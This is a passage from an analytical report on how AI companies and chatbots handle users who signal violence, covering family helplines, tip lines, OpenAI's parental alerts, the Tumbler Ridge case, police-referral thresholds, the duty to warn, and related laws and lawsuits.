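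Many participants wanted to be the ones to talk to the person. An assistant can help the sister plan this conversation, perhaps by suggesting that she describe the changes she has noticed, ask directly whether he is thinking of hurting anyone, and listen to the answer. Arguing about his politics probably won't help. If he has threatened her or seems likely to react violently, she shouldn't confront him at all.

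Research on problem drinking provides good evidence that coaching relatives can bring a reluctant person into treatment. Miller, Meyers and Tonigan (1999) randomly assigned 130 people worried about someone's drinking to one of three approaches. Among those who learned to reward sobriety and choose good moments to suggest treatment, 64% got the drinker to start it, compared with 30% of those who prepared a family confrontation and 13% of those referred to a support group for themselves. The trial dealt with drinking rather than planned violence, and the relatives saw a therapist for several sessions, but it shows that how a family raises the subject can make a large difference.

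Relatives may also be able to put a gun out of reach. The US Secret Service reported in 2019 that about three-quarters of the school attackers who used firearms had taken them from the home of a parent or other close relative. A parent can lock up a gun or store it elsewhere without proving that a child intends to use it.

Keeping guns away from someone is harder when that person is an adult who owns them, and trying to take a gun from an angry man is dangerous. Many American states let relatives or the police ask a court for an order that temporarily removes someone's guns. Wintemute and colleagues (2019) described 21 cases in California in which someone sought such an order because of a threatened mass shooting. None of the threatened shootings had happened, but the researchers couldn't tell how many would have happened without the orders. An assistant can explain who may apply and what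 evidence a court will need, though it must get the local law right.

A worried relative may not be telling the truth. A controlling husband could describe his wife as dangerous to discredit her, and a man who asks about a "friend" may be asking about himself. The assistant usually can't find out, so it should give advice that is safe even if the story is false. It can explain how to seek help without inventing details for an accusation or helping the user track the other person.

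The chatbot tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, K-Bench and the Christchurch Call's project with Digital Public Square all simulate the person at risk, so a good result on any of them is weak evidence that a chatbot advises relatives well. To test that advice, researchers could start with the scenarios from the American interviews. They could present each one to a chatbot as a sister's question, add or remove a gun or a date, and ask threat assessors to score the advice. They could also change only the brother's race or religion and see whether the chatbot became quicker to recommend calling the police.

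### What people report to tip lines

American schools have extensive experience collecting warnings from bystanders. After the 1999 Columbine shooting, a state commission found that a code of silence had kept students from passing on what they knew. By 2024, 34 states had a school tip line, according to *Bullying, Suicide, Substance Use, and Mass Harm* (Thulin, Goodrum and colleagues, 2026).

Colorado's Safe2Tell, which began in 2004, was the first. Safe2Tell's *Annual Report 2024-2025 School Year* (2026) counts 31,177 reports, the highest total yet and 11% more than the year before. Bystanders sent 90% of them. The most common subjects were suicide threats (10.3%), bullying (8.6%) and concerns about school staff (8.3%). A small share of reports concern planned attacks. Axios' *Safe2Tell remains Colorado's key tool to battle school violence* (2022) counted 266 such reports between the start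 of the 2021–22 school year and late May.

Safe2Tell classed only 2.2% of its reports, nearly 700, as false, but it counts a report as false only if it was malicious. It classed 96.6% as valid, meaning that people sent them in good faith, whether or not they were right. For example, 620 of the 2,568 concerns about staff turned out to be unfounded. Another 3,975 reports repeated a concern somebody had already raised, so there were more reports than incidents.

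The charity Sandy Hook Promise runs Say Something, a programme that trains students to recognise warning signs and takes their tips. In North Carolina, crisis counsellors read each tip, can ask the sender questions through an encrypted chat, and decide whether it needs an emergency response or can wait for school staff. The state's system received 18,024 tips between November 2019 and May 2023. Thulin and colleagues read a random sample of 2,739 and found that 8.1% concerned a possible mass shooting or planned school attack. Suicide appeared in 21.2% and bullying in 20.2%. About a tenth of the sample was irrelevant, such as complaints about the queue of cars outside school.

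Sandy Hook Promise credits the North Carolina system with averting six planned school attacks, preventing 38 acts of school violence and intervening in 109 imminent suicide crises, according to the American Academy of Pediatrics (2024). If 8.1% of the 18,024 tips concerned mass harm, that is about 1,460 tips, or roughly 240 for every averted attack. Several tips may have concerned the same plot, and others may have prevented harm that nobody could confirm. Even so, most students who report possible mass harm are apparently not describing an imminent attack.

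This rate of false alarms is tolerable partly because the response to a tip is often mild. Schools or responders notified parents in 39% of cases, while 22.2% led to school discipline and 15.6% to a police welfare check. If armed officers went to a student's home after every tip, the same rate would be much harder to defend.

The count of six averted attacks comes from the tip line's operator. *Securing schools, protecting minds*, a review of ways to keep weapons out of schools, notes that the research behind these figures relied on administrative data collected afterwards. Such records can show that somebody sent a tip and that staff found a plan, but not that the student would have carried it out or that nobody would have spoken up without the tip line.

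A randomized trial in Miami gives stronger evidence, though about everyday violence. Researchers compared middle schools that introduced Say Something with schools that did not. The Office of Justice Programs, part of the US Justice Department, reports that students at schools with the system experienced 13.5% fewer violent incidents. Students reported the incidents themselves, and the programme combined training with the tip line, so the trial can't separate their effects. With only 19 schools, it was also far too small to measure an effect on shootings.

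An assistant could make tips more useful by asking for details that are often missing. Thulin and colleagues describe missing information as a main limitation of tip lines, and only about one in six people who contacted Safe2Tell stayed to answer a follow-up question. Before a student sends a tip, an assistant could ask who said what, when, where, and whether anyone mentioned a weapon. The student should then check the wording of the tip and send it himself, so that a model's guess doesn't end up in a police file as something he saw.

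### Averted plots and family helplines

The Secret Service's *Averting Targeted School Violence* (2021) examined 67 plots against American schools that were stopped between 2006 and 2018. Most were discovered because the plotters had talked about them, and friends and classmates were the most likely to have heard. The study supports teaching students to report what they hear, but like other research on foiled plots, it leaves out plots that nobody discovered. *An evaluation of completed and averted school shootings* argues for recording averted attacks systematically, because they may show what protected a school as well as what went wrong.

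Parents and partners of adults often have no school to contact. The Australian interviews helped shape Step Together, a telephone and online service in New South Wales that supports and informs people worried about someone's extremism. The British study led to Act Early, a national campaign and website, but the police run it, which may put off the relatives who most want to talk to someone other than the police first. Melvin Bledsoe, whose son shot two soldiers outside a recruiting office in Arkansas in 2009, co-founded Parents for Peace, which offers a helpline to American families.

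One of these services would probably help the sister more than a suicide line would, because its staff expect calls about somebody else. But neither the number of calls nor callers' gratitude can show that a helpline prevents violence. Staff may never meet the man they are discussing. With the caller's permission, they could ask a few months later whether he had accepted help, whether his guns were still in the house and whether the family was still talking to him. An AI company could ask the same questions of relatives who agreed to a follow-up.

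### Alerts to parents

OpenAI's parental alerts can reach a parent who has noticed no warning signs. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, the parent and teenager must first link their accounts. Either can send the invitation, but the other must accept it. Alerts are then on by default, but the parent cannot read the teenager's conversations.

OpenAI alerts parents about violence only when it deactivates the teenager's account. According to a July 2026 update to *Einführung von Kindersicherungen* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of its parental controls, these alerts are not intended for fiction, gaming, news, politics, general anger or abstract questions. This narrow rule spares many harmless teenagers an alarming conversation at home. But parents get no violence alert if their child's messages worry the reviewers and OpenAI does not deactivate the account. For self-harm,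 a serious concern is enough to trigger an alert. The planned alert for paused accounts would partly close this gap.

OpenAI's alert gives a parent little to act on. In the example Engadget describes, the parent sees an "important update" and can open a message saying that OpenAI has deactivated the child's account for breaking its rules on violent acts. OpenAI's support staff will not provide the transcript. A father therefore can't tell whether his son made a vague threat or named a classmate and a day, but he still has to decide whether to lock up a rifle or call the school.

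Moonshot, a company that works to prevent online violence, advised OpenAI on these features. Moonshot's founder, Vidhya Ramalingam, says in OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) that notifying parents "with a route to more context" is a critical first step. OpenAI could provide some of that context without quoting the chat, for example by telling parents whether the teenager mentioned a particular target or access to a weapon.

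Parents also need to know where to get help. An August version of OpenAI's help page *Parental controls in ChatGPT* said that only self-harm alerts would include links to support resources. The later version says any alert may include them "when available". It also says that trained staff review self-harm concerns before an alert goes out, but that the review of deactivated accounts "may differ". A parent therefore cannot be sure that a person has checked a violence alert.

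Alerts may also fail to arrive. *ChatGPT Safety Notifications* (Nelson, 2026) describes repeated, unsuccessful attempts to trigger one from a teenager's linked account. Nelson's company sells software for monitoring children, the test was informal, and it took place before OpenAI added the violence alert. Still, the result gives parents a reason not to take the absence of an alert as reassurance.

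A teenager's consent to linking accounts with a parent may not be fully voluntary. Teenagers have to accept the link and can end it at any time, but a parent who pays for the phone can make acceptance a condition of having it. If a teenager unlinks the accounts, OpenAI tells the parent. That discourages a dangerous teenager from quietly switching off the alerts, but it also exposes a girl who unlinks her account because she is afraid of her father, who might beat her over an alert about something she wrote in anger.

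The link between a parent's account and a teenager's ends when OpenAI identifies the user as 18 or older. Most mass shooters are adults, so parental alerts could cover few of them, though the youngest shooters are the most likely to tell someone before they attack.

### Trusted contacts and dangerous ones

Trusted Contact, the version for adults, does not cover violence towards others. The sample message in OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* names the user, encourages the contact to get in touch and adds that the contact is not responsible for keeping the user safe. An adult who chose their own contact and gets a warning from ChatGPT before any alert has consented much more clearly than a teenager whose parent insisted on linking their accounts.

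Extending the feature to violence would give some people a useful option between a helpline number and the police. A man who is frightened by his own rages could nominate his brother while he is calm. Since violent and suicidal thoughts often occur together, the brother may already be the person OpenAI would alert about suicide.

The contact may be the intended victim. Geller, Booty and Crifasi (2021) found that 59% of American mass shootings between 2014 and 2019 were related to domestic violence. A man might nominate his wife when he sets up the account and be planning to kill her a year later. An alert with advice to leave could save her life, but the present wording would encourage her to check in with him. Other contacts might share the user's grievance, or might have abused him and would use the message to frighten him.

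OpenAI could reduce these risks by asking users to choose separately whom to notify about violence, and by having reviewers check whether the contact appears in the conversation as a target, an abuser or an ally. The warning to the user could offer a different contact or a counsellor. But reviewers would miss a wife whom the user never names, and a warning might prompt a determined attacker to act sooner. An alert about violence would also need different advice from one about suicide, because a brother who rushes over to help could face a gun.

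## When companies report users to the police, and what the law says

If a company decides that a user is dangerous and nobody close to the user is in a position to act, it has to choose whether to call the police. OpenAI faced that choice over a user in British Columbia in June 2025 and did not call. Eight months later she killed eight people, and her case has influenced OpenAI's rules, a Canadian bill and dozens of lawsuits.

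### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

The user described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). OpenAI's automated system flagged her account, and about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some took her messages as a sign of real violence to come and urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police. The leaders decided not to, but OpenAI banned the account.

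She then opened a second account. OpenAI tries to detect people who return after a ban, but it missed her. On 10 February 2026, when she was 18, she carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. She killed eight people and injured at least 25, and police found her dead at the secondary school, apparently by suicide. About two weeks later, O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, wrote to a Canadian minister that the company had found the second account only after the attacker's name became public. The company gave the account to the police after finding it.

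The public still doesn't know what the Tumbler Ridge shooter wrote or how ChatGPT replied. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, reports that British Columbia's government asked for the records and the company refused. Wilkins writes that the shooter relied heavily on ChatGPT to plan the attack, but outsiders can't check this without the logs. The "scenarios" might have been rehearsals for an attack or something closer to fiction, and the leaders' decision would look much worse if they were rehearsals.

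OpenAI told the Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress an unnecessary police visit can cause a family. Both concerns are legitimate, but some of the employees who debated the case thought the risk of violence outweighed them, and OpenAI has not explained why its leaders disagreed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in a letter in April, as Fortune (2026) reports.

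The company also had few options between banning her and calling the police. It did not introduce parental controls until that autumn. She had dropped out of school four years before the attack, according to SAN's *Police identify Canada school shooter, detail history of mental health checks*, so a school threat assessment team might not have taken the case either.

### The old threshold and the new one

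In June 2025, OpenAI referred users to the police only if it saw a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. O'Leary wrote that reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met this threshold. Under the threshold it published in April 2026, OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

The wording has hardly changed, but reviewers may now find such a risk even if the user has not discussed a target, a means and a time. O'Leary wrote that under these criteria OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered that account today.

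That assurance is hard to evaluate, since almost any violent message looks more alarming once its author has killed people. OpenAI could test it by mixing the Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversation with those of other users it banned for violence, removing the names, and asking reviewers who don't recognise the case which users they would refer to the police under the new criteria. The criteria would be a clear improvement if the reviewers picked out the attacker and very few others, but if they also picked out hundreds of people who never hurt anyone, referring her would mean sending the police to many harmless users too.

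The word "imminent" also restricts referrals less than it seems to. An attack eight months away is not imminent in the ordinary sense. If OpenAI would now have referred her in June 2025, it must be treating a possibility of violence in the near future as enough, whether or not the user has a plan.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with experts "several months ago", so the company may have loosened them before the attack. In that case, it could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had recently banned for violence, and might have reached this one in time. OpenAI has not said whether it rechecked any of them. Rechecking is an obvious step whenever a company lowers its threshold, and it would take fairly little work because reviewers have already read the conversations.

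### What a referral could have achieved

British Columbia's government argues that a single phone call to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) could have prevented the shooting. But the RCMP already knew the attacker. Unpublished's *What we have learned about the warning signs* reports that officers had gone to her home several times over the years because of concerns about her mental health, most recently in spring 2025, and had apprehended her several times for assessment under the province's Mental Health Act. They had also seized guns from the home about two years before the attack. Global News (2026) reports that they returned the guns after a successful court petition. There were also public signs, including a Roblox game she had made that simulated a mass shooting.

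A referral in June 2025 would therefore have reached officers who had seen her only a few months earlier. It would have added to their file that she had described gun violence for days, which calls for different questions than poor mental health alone. Officers could have asked about her access to weapons, sought another assessment, searched for her other online activity, or tried to remove any guns in the home.

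This was much less certain to work than the province suggests. Earlier assessments had ended with her going home. The police have not published the date they returned the guns, and in the days after the attack little was known about how she had obtained the weapons she used. The effect of one visit also might not have lasted eight months. In Southport, several agencies knew about the attacker and none took charge. Here, too, a referral from an AI company could have become one more report that no agency acted on.

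A referral could still be worth making without being certain to work. A one-in-ten chance of preventing eight deaths would save 0.8 lives on average, which would justify a good deal of distress to one user and her family. But OpenAI's leaders needed a rule for everyone who wrote similar things, not just for her, and most of those people would never attack anyone.

### What happened to other users whom companies reported

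OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026. At that rate it would make about 800 a year, fewer than a tenth of the 10,700 users left after human review in the earlier worked example. Either its staff refer only some of the alarming users they find, or they find far fewer than the example assumed.

OpenAI wrote in its 30 October post that referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". According to Rijo, it linked to two news reports as support. One was about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. The other was about the Brazilian farmer accused of discussing a plan to kill his son. He left custody on 13 August after 54 days, so he must have entered it around 20 June, and OpenAI's referral came before the quarter the post covers.

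The best-documented referral comes from the same county and may be the same case. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report that relays USA Today, describes Zhou, a 25-year-old analyst whom Goldman Sachs had dismissed. In March 2026 he began telling ChatGPT about a break-up with his girlfriend of six months. He described her interests and the places she often went, and soon threatened to rape and kill her and then kill himself. He wrote that he would kill her before the end of the month.

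OpenAI alerted the FBI, and in May federal agents gave two months of his messages to the county sheriff's office. By then he was also threatening her family. An officer who read the messages thought they showed rehearsal and planning and could not be dismissed as vague venting. Police visited the woman to check that she was safe. She told them she had ended the relationship by phone because she was afraid of his reaction. She said he had kept contacting her since, sometimes from numbers generated by apps, and she had saved screenshots.

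Police arrested Zhou that month. Prosecutors charged him with aggravated stalking, written threats to kill and unlawful use of a phone, which together carried up to 25 years in prison. In August he pleaded guilty to all three charges in return for eight years' probation and no felony conviction on his record.

Nobody can say whether he would have killed her, but this is the strongest public example of a useful referral because the police had a named victim to protect and could compare her screenshots with what he had typed. A referral about someone who threatens no one in particular would give officers much less to work with. The timing is less reassuring because Zhou wrote about killing her within weeks. The delay could have been at OpenAI or the FBI, since the published account does not give the date of OpenAI's referral.

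Anthropic reported two Claude users within about six weeks, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*. On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a man told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic told the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned him. He told The San Francisco Standard that he had been joking.

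The second user was a 30-year-old woman in Florida. Early one Saturday in October, she told Claude that she would shoot up the county sheriff's office, and the following night she wrote that she had gotten a new gun. She later told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

| Person reported | Alleged content of the chats | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian farmer, 36 | Killing his son and attacking the police | 54 days in custody, then an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son; denies guilt |
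| Zhou, 25, Florida | Raping and killing a former girlfriend | Guilty pleas to three felonies; eight years' probation |
| Claude user, San Francisco | Killing Anthropic's chief executive with a newly bought rifle | Account ban; no arrest or charge by 4 September |
| Claude user, 30, Florida | Shooting up a sheriff's office | Arrest at home; felony charge |

Anthropic called the police more than three days after the first threat to Amodei. If the company believed that a man with a rifle was about to kill its chief executive, that was far too slow. If it didn't believe an attack was imminent, its threshold for calling the police is lower than that. Its spokesperson told the Standard that its process had worked as intended, but Anthropic has not published a threshold that would let anyone check this.

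These four cases are probably not typical. Reporters tend to learn of a referral from an arrest or a police report, so the public hears little about cases in which officers visited someone and found nothing wrong. It would be useful to know how many referrals ended that way, how many led to treatment or an arrest, and how long each took from the first alarming message. OpenAI may not have these figures, since the police don't have to tell a company what came of its tip, but it could ask them for at least a brief reply.

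OpenAI's first safety report, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026 and include anonymised examples. A few well-chosen examples could make almost any policy look good, so the company should also report how many referrals came to nothing.

### The therapist's duty in Tarasoff

American arguments about whether companies should have to report users to the police usually begin with a murder in 1969. Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at the University of California, told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist asked the campus police to confine him. Officers detained him briefly, found him rational and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned her, and he killed her soon afterwards.

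Tatiana Tarasoff's parents sued the university. In 1976, the California Supreme Court held in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a potential victim once they determine, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to that person. Reasonable care may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps.

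*Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) explains that state laws still differ. In 29 states, therapists have a duty to warn or protect. Another 17 allow but do not require them to disclose a threat, and four have neither rule. In California, a therapist can satisfy the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police.

The facts of the Tarasoff case support police referral less than people sometimes assume. Poddar's therapist called the police, who released Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the officers didn't take the danger seriously. Police gave Zhou's former girlfriend much of the help that Tarasoff never received.

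In the best-known study of the duty's effects, Edwards (2014) compared American states before and after they adopted different versions of it, and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by about 5%. Patients may hide violent thoughts if they know the therapist must report them, and therapists may avoid dangerous patients or stop asking about violence. Either way, some people would miss treatment that might have prevented a killing.

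A 5% increase in all homicides seems too large for this rule to have caused entirely, since few killers are in therapy when they kill. States that adopted a mandatory duty may also have differed in other ways that the study could not fully control for. But the mechanism is plausible, and it would apply to chatbots. Someone who knows that an assistant must report him can say nothing or switch to a model that runs on his own computer.

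Many therapists surveyed by Givelber, Bowers and Blitch (1984) also misunderstood the duty, believing the court had required them to warn the victim when it required only reasonable care. AI companies' lawyers would read a statute more carefully, but a company under pressure might still treat a flexible duty as an instruction to report everyone.

### Whether AI companies should have a similar duty

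The case for extending the duty is that a company may be the only one that knows of a threat, which would leave the potential victims with no other protection. A reviewer who has read a detailed plan can call the police within minutes and with almost no effort. Lior adds that therapists have to break a strong promise of confidentiality to warn anyone, while AI companies owe their users much less, so a duty to report would conflict with fewer of their other obligations.

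That last point describes American law accurately, but it is a weak reason for the duty. The lack of strong privacy rules for chatbots does not mean users have agreed to go without privacy, and the Florida woman who treated Claude as a diary evidently expected some. If lawmakers gave chats the same protection as therapy, the argument would no longer hold.

Lior also discusses several objections. Even trained clinicians predict violence badly, and reviewers at an AI company are usually not clinicians and never meet the user. A therapist sees dozens of patients and an AI company has hundreds of millions of users, so the same error rate would produce far more false reports. There may also be no identifiable person to warn. Police do not believe the Tumbler Ridge attacker was targeting anyone specific at the school. A California therapist who had heard the same things might have had no duty to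 warn, because the duty there covers victims the therapist could reasonably identify.

Another objection is that a duty based on knowledge gives companies a reason to avoid learning about threats. Lior, in *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*, proposes a narrow duty that would apply only after an automated system had flagged a user and people had reviewed the case. This would have covered Tumbler Ridge without requiring companies to search every conversation. But a company could avoid the duty by employing fewer reviewers, and human review removes most false positives. Lior expects courts to reject wilful blindness, which seems likely where a company switches off a working system. Wilful blindness would be harder to prove against a company that never built a good system.

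The penalties for breaking a reporting duty matter as much as its wording. The earlier rule for deciding when to call the police counted harm to everyone, but the penalties a company faces may not reflect all of that harm. A company that could lose a large lawsuit over a missed attacker, but would rarely pay anything for a mistaken referral, would gain by reporting even people who are very unlikely to be dangerous. A fair duty would therefore need to penalize careless reports as well as failures to report, or at least protect a company that followed a reasonable procedure and turned out to be wrong.

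### What American law allows and what it could compel

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 already allows companies to refer users to the police in some emergencies, but does not require them to. The Act generally forbids online services to reveal the contents of their users' communications. However, a provider may disclose them to a government body if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay.

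OpenAI's requirement that a risk be imminent fits this exception. If the company also reported anyone who might attack within the next year, it could have trouble showing an emergency. Lawyers can also dispute whether the Act covers chatbots, since Congress wrote it for services such as email, before chatbots existed. If the Act does not cover them, the limits on reporting come mainly from state law and the company's promises to its users.

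The emergency exception allows disclosure only to the government. A company would need another legal basis to send a threatened woman the contents of a user's chats, so a duty modelled on Tarasoff could require what federal law forbids unless Congress changed the Act. The practical solution is to give the messages to the police and ask them to warn her. The Act also counts only American bodies as government, which may partly explain why OpenAI told the FBI about the Brazilian farmer and left the FBI to inform Brazil.

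Compulsory scanning raises a constitutional problem. The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches by the government, and the police usually need a warrant to read private messages. The amendment does not restrict a company that searches its own service for its own reasons, so the police can normally use what the company gives them. But courts may treat a private party as an agent of the government if the government makes it search. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment even to some drug tests that federal rules allowed but did not require private railways to perform, because the government had strongly encouraged the tests.

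If a law forced OpenAI to scan every chat for threats and report what it found, a defendant could argue that the government had searched his messages without a warrant. A judge who agreed might exclude the chats from the trial, and might also exclude a gun that officers found because of them, which could make the defendant harder to convict.

Congress avoided much of this problem in the law on child sexual abuse material. Companies must report such material when they become aware of it, but the statute does not require them to search for it, and courts have often relied on this in treating their scans as private. A law on violent threats could likewise require reporting without requiring searches. But threats have to be interpreted, whereas software can match a known abuse image to a stored copy, and possessing the image is itself a crime. OpenAI made 126,597 reports of child sexual abuse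 material to the national clearinghouse in the first half of 2026. If a legal duty led companies to report violent chats on anything like that scale, the police would be unable to investigate most of them.

### Europe and Britain

European Union law comes closer to a general duty. Under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, a hosting service, which stores information that users provide, must promptly inform the authorities if it learns of information suggesting that someone has committed or is likely to commit a crime threatening a person's life or safety. The same law forbids governments to impose a general obligation to monitor users, so the duty begins only when the company becomes aware of such information. It is unsettled how far a private conversation with an assistant counts as hosting. If it does count, a company might have had to report a European user in the position of the Tumbler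 Ridge attacker, because Article 18 doesn't require the crime to be imminent.

The United Kingdom has no general duty to report a planned crime, but the Terrorism Act 2000 makes an exception for terrorism. Anyone who knows or believes they have information that might help prevent an act of terrorism commits an offence if they do not disclose it as soon as reasonably practicable, unless they have a reasonable excuse. The legal definition of terrorism requires a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. A reviewer in London who read a neo-Nazi's plan to attack an office would therefore have to report it, but would usually have a choice if a dismissed employee had written the same plan out of revenge. Data protection law in both the EU and the UK allows companies to disclose a user's data to the police to protect someone's life.

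### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada's response to Tumbler Ridge began with promises from OpenAI. CIPPIC, a public-interest technology law clinic, argued that enforceable obligations are needed because what companies do falls short of such promises. The government's bill would create some enforceable obligations.

The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* says chatbot services would have to interrupt a conversation if a user expresses suicidal thoughts, an intention to harm himself, or an intention to commit acts that could cause death or serious bodily harm to others. The service would then have to direct him to immediately available support that lets him interact with a human being. A new Digital Safety Commission would enforce the rules, partly through digital safety plans in which companies describe how they comply. Penalties could reach C$10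 million or 3% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

Requiring immediate human help would be better than displaying a telephone number. A company could not meet the requirement with a helpline that had closed for the night, as the one linked to Pornhub's chatbot had. But few crisis lines seem to have counsellors who know how to talk to a man planning to kill his colleagues, and the bill cannot create them. Its effect would also depend largely on whether "interrupt" meant a brief pause or a locked account.

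Under the bill, the commission would issue guidelines on when a service should notify the RCMP about signs that someone will cause death or serious harm, but the bill does not itself require companies to call the police. At first, guidelines could be more useful than a statutory duty because the commission could revise them as evidence accumulates. They would also give a company's reviewers and executives a standard the company did not write when they disagree, as OpenAI's did. To write good guidelines, the commission would need information about past referrals, which the police are better placed than the companies to supply.

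Regulations would determine which chatbots Bill C-34 covers. The bill was not yet law on 19 October 2026, when the justice minister tabled a statement on its constitutional implications, and Parliament does not appear to have passed it by early December. The statement, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable searches among the rights the bill could affect.

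### California's PAUSE Act

California's proposed Protective AI Use Safety and Escalation Act, or PAUSE Act, relies more on human reviewers. It would apply to companion chatbots, which the state defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought that general assistants such as ChatGPT could fall within this definition, according to the committee's analysis of the Act, *AB 1988* (2026).

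The procedure starts with a "credible crisis expression", a statement that reasonably indicates an intent or desire to harm oneself or others. The company would have to judge this from context, not only keywords. After the first such statement, the chatbot would show a sympathetic warning with links to the 988 crisis line. If the user made another within 72 hours, the chatbot would stop replying until an employee or contractor had read the statements in context, decided what to do and recorded the reasons. The company could not describe the pause as a punishment.

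The ban on punitive language is sensible, but the rule on pauses is riskier. The committee's analysis gives no deadline for the review, so someone who repeated a suicidal thought at 3 a.m. could be left with no one to talk to until a reviewer was free. The rule would also require people to read far more private conversations than OpenAI's staff probably do now, because suicidal statements are much more common than violent ones.

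If the Act had applied in June 2025, OpenAI might still not have notified the authorities about the Tumbler Ridge attacker. People had already reviewed her account, and the bill lets each company decide in its own policy when to notify them. But OpenAI would have had to record why it didn't. The bill would also require companies to run a system to detect crisis expressions. A defendant whose chats reached the police through that system could argue that the state had compelled the search. That argument is mostly unavailable now because companies' current arrangements are voluntary.

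The committee considered the bill on 16 April 2026, and the Health Committee was due to consider it next. It is unclear what happened to the bill after that. California's two-year legislative session has since ended, so unless the bill had already passed, its supporters will have to introduce a new one.

### Lawsuits over the failure to warn

Courts may decide whether AI companies have a duty before any legislature does. Families of the Tumbler Ridge victims have sued OpenAI in California, and witnesses to the shooting announced 30 more lawsuits in early September 2026. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the company for walking away from mediation.

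British Columbia said in July that it would sue too, and on 21 September it announced that it had filed its case in a federal court in San Francisco. According to Weichel, the province alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended a referral to the RCMP and that the company's leadership refused. This goes further than the Journal's account, in which some employees urged a referral. The province also alleges that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when its protections were inadequate. Any money the province wins would support the town, including by replacing the school where the shooting took place. No court has tested these allegations.

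To win a negligence claim, the plaintiffs will generally have to show that OpenAI owed the victims a duty, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their injuries. Duty will be difficult to show because American law does not usually require anyone to protect strangers from a third person. Therapists are an exception because of their special relationship with their patients, and a court would have to decide whether a company's relationship with its user is similar enough. The internal debate should help the plaintiffs show a lack of reasonable care, since it suggests that the danger was visible at the time. Causation depends on what the RCMP would have done with the information, and the officers' earlier visits could help either side.

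OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims so that they can proceed in British Columbia instead. It points out that many witnesses and records are there and that the case involves local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. The province points out in reply that OpenAI's decision not to call the police happened in the United States. OpenAI's argument also suggests a likely defence, that other institutions had more power to prevent the attack.

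Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man, killed himself after a long relationship with Google's Gemini. His father's complaint alleges that Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content and that the company never restricted it. The legal claims concern a defective product and a failure to warn about its dangers, rather than a failure to warn the police about a user. Lior thinks the facts could also support a duty to protect. But the 38 automated flags do not show that any person read the conversations, and if nobody did, Lior's own narrow duty would not have applied.

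The most immediate effect of the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits may be that the public learns more about the case. If a judge in either country lets the cases go ahead, the plaintiffs can seek the attacker's conversations and OpenAI's internal messages about them. Those records would show what the employees who wanted to call the police had seen.

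## When help becomes surveillance: objections and safeguards

The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits accuse OpenAI of telling the police too little, while civil-liberties groups worry that companies will read and report too much. Even a well-meaning company can do harm by reading and reporting too much, including to users whose conversations no one reviews, because they change what they type in case someone does.

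### What people stop saying

Users who fear being reported may stop telling an assistant about violent or suicidal thoughts, and those who stop may be the ones who most need a reply.

The best-known evidence that surveillance changes online behaviour comes from Wikipedia traffic before and after June 2013, when newspapers published Edward Snowden's disclosures. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted views of 48 articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", between January 2012 and August 2014. Average monthly views fell from 2.78 million before the disclosures to 2.25 million afterwards, a drop of 19%, although reading the articles was legal.

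It is less clear how long the effect lasted. With all 48 articles included, views dropped suddenly by about 995,000 a month, then went on rising much as before. Penney then removed the article on Hamas, whose readership had soared during two wars in Gaza. The sudden drop shrank to about 694,000, but the trend afterwards reversed, from a gain of 41,000 views each month to a loss of 26,000. The evidence for a lasting chill therefore depends on excluding that article. Penney also had no true control group, because the news reached everyone at once, though he compared the articles with others unlikely to worry anybody.

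*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) used Google data on 282 search terms in eleven countries. In Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, Tucker says that people in America's main trading partners searched less for terms that might interest a government, such as "anthrax", and for personal terms such as "eating disorder". The drop in personal searches is closer to the worry about chatbots, because people with an eating disorder had no reason to think American intelligence was looking for them.

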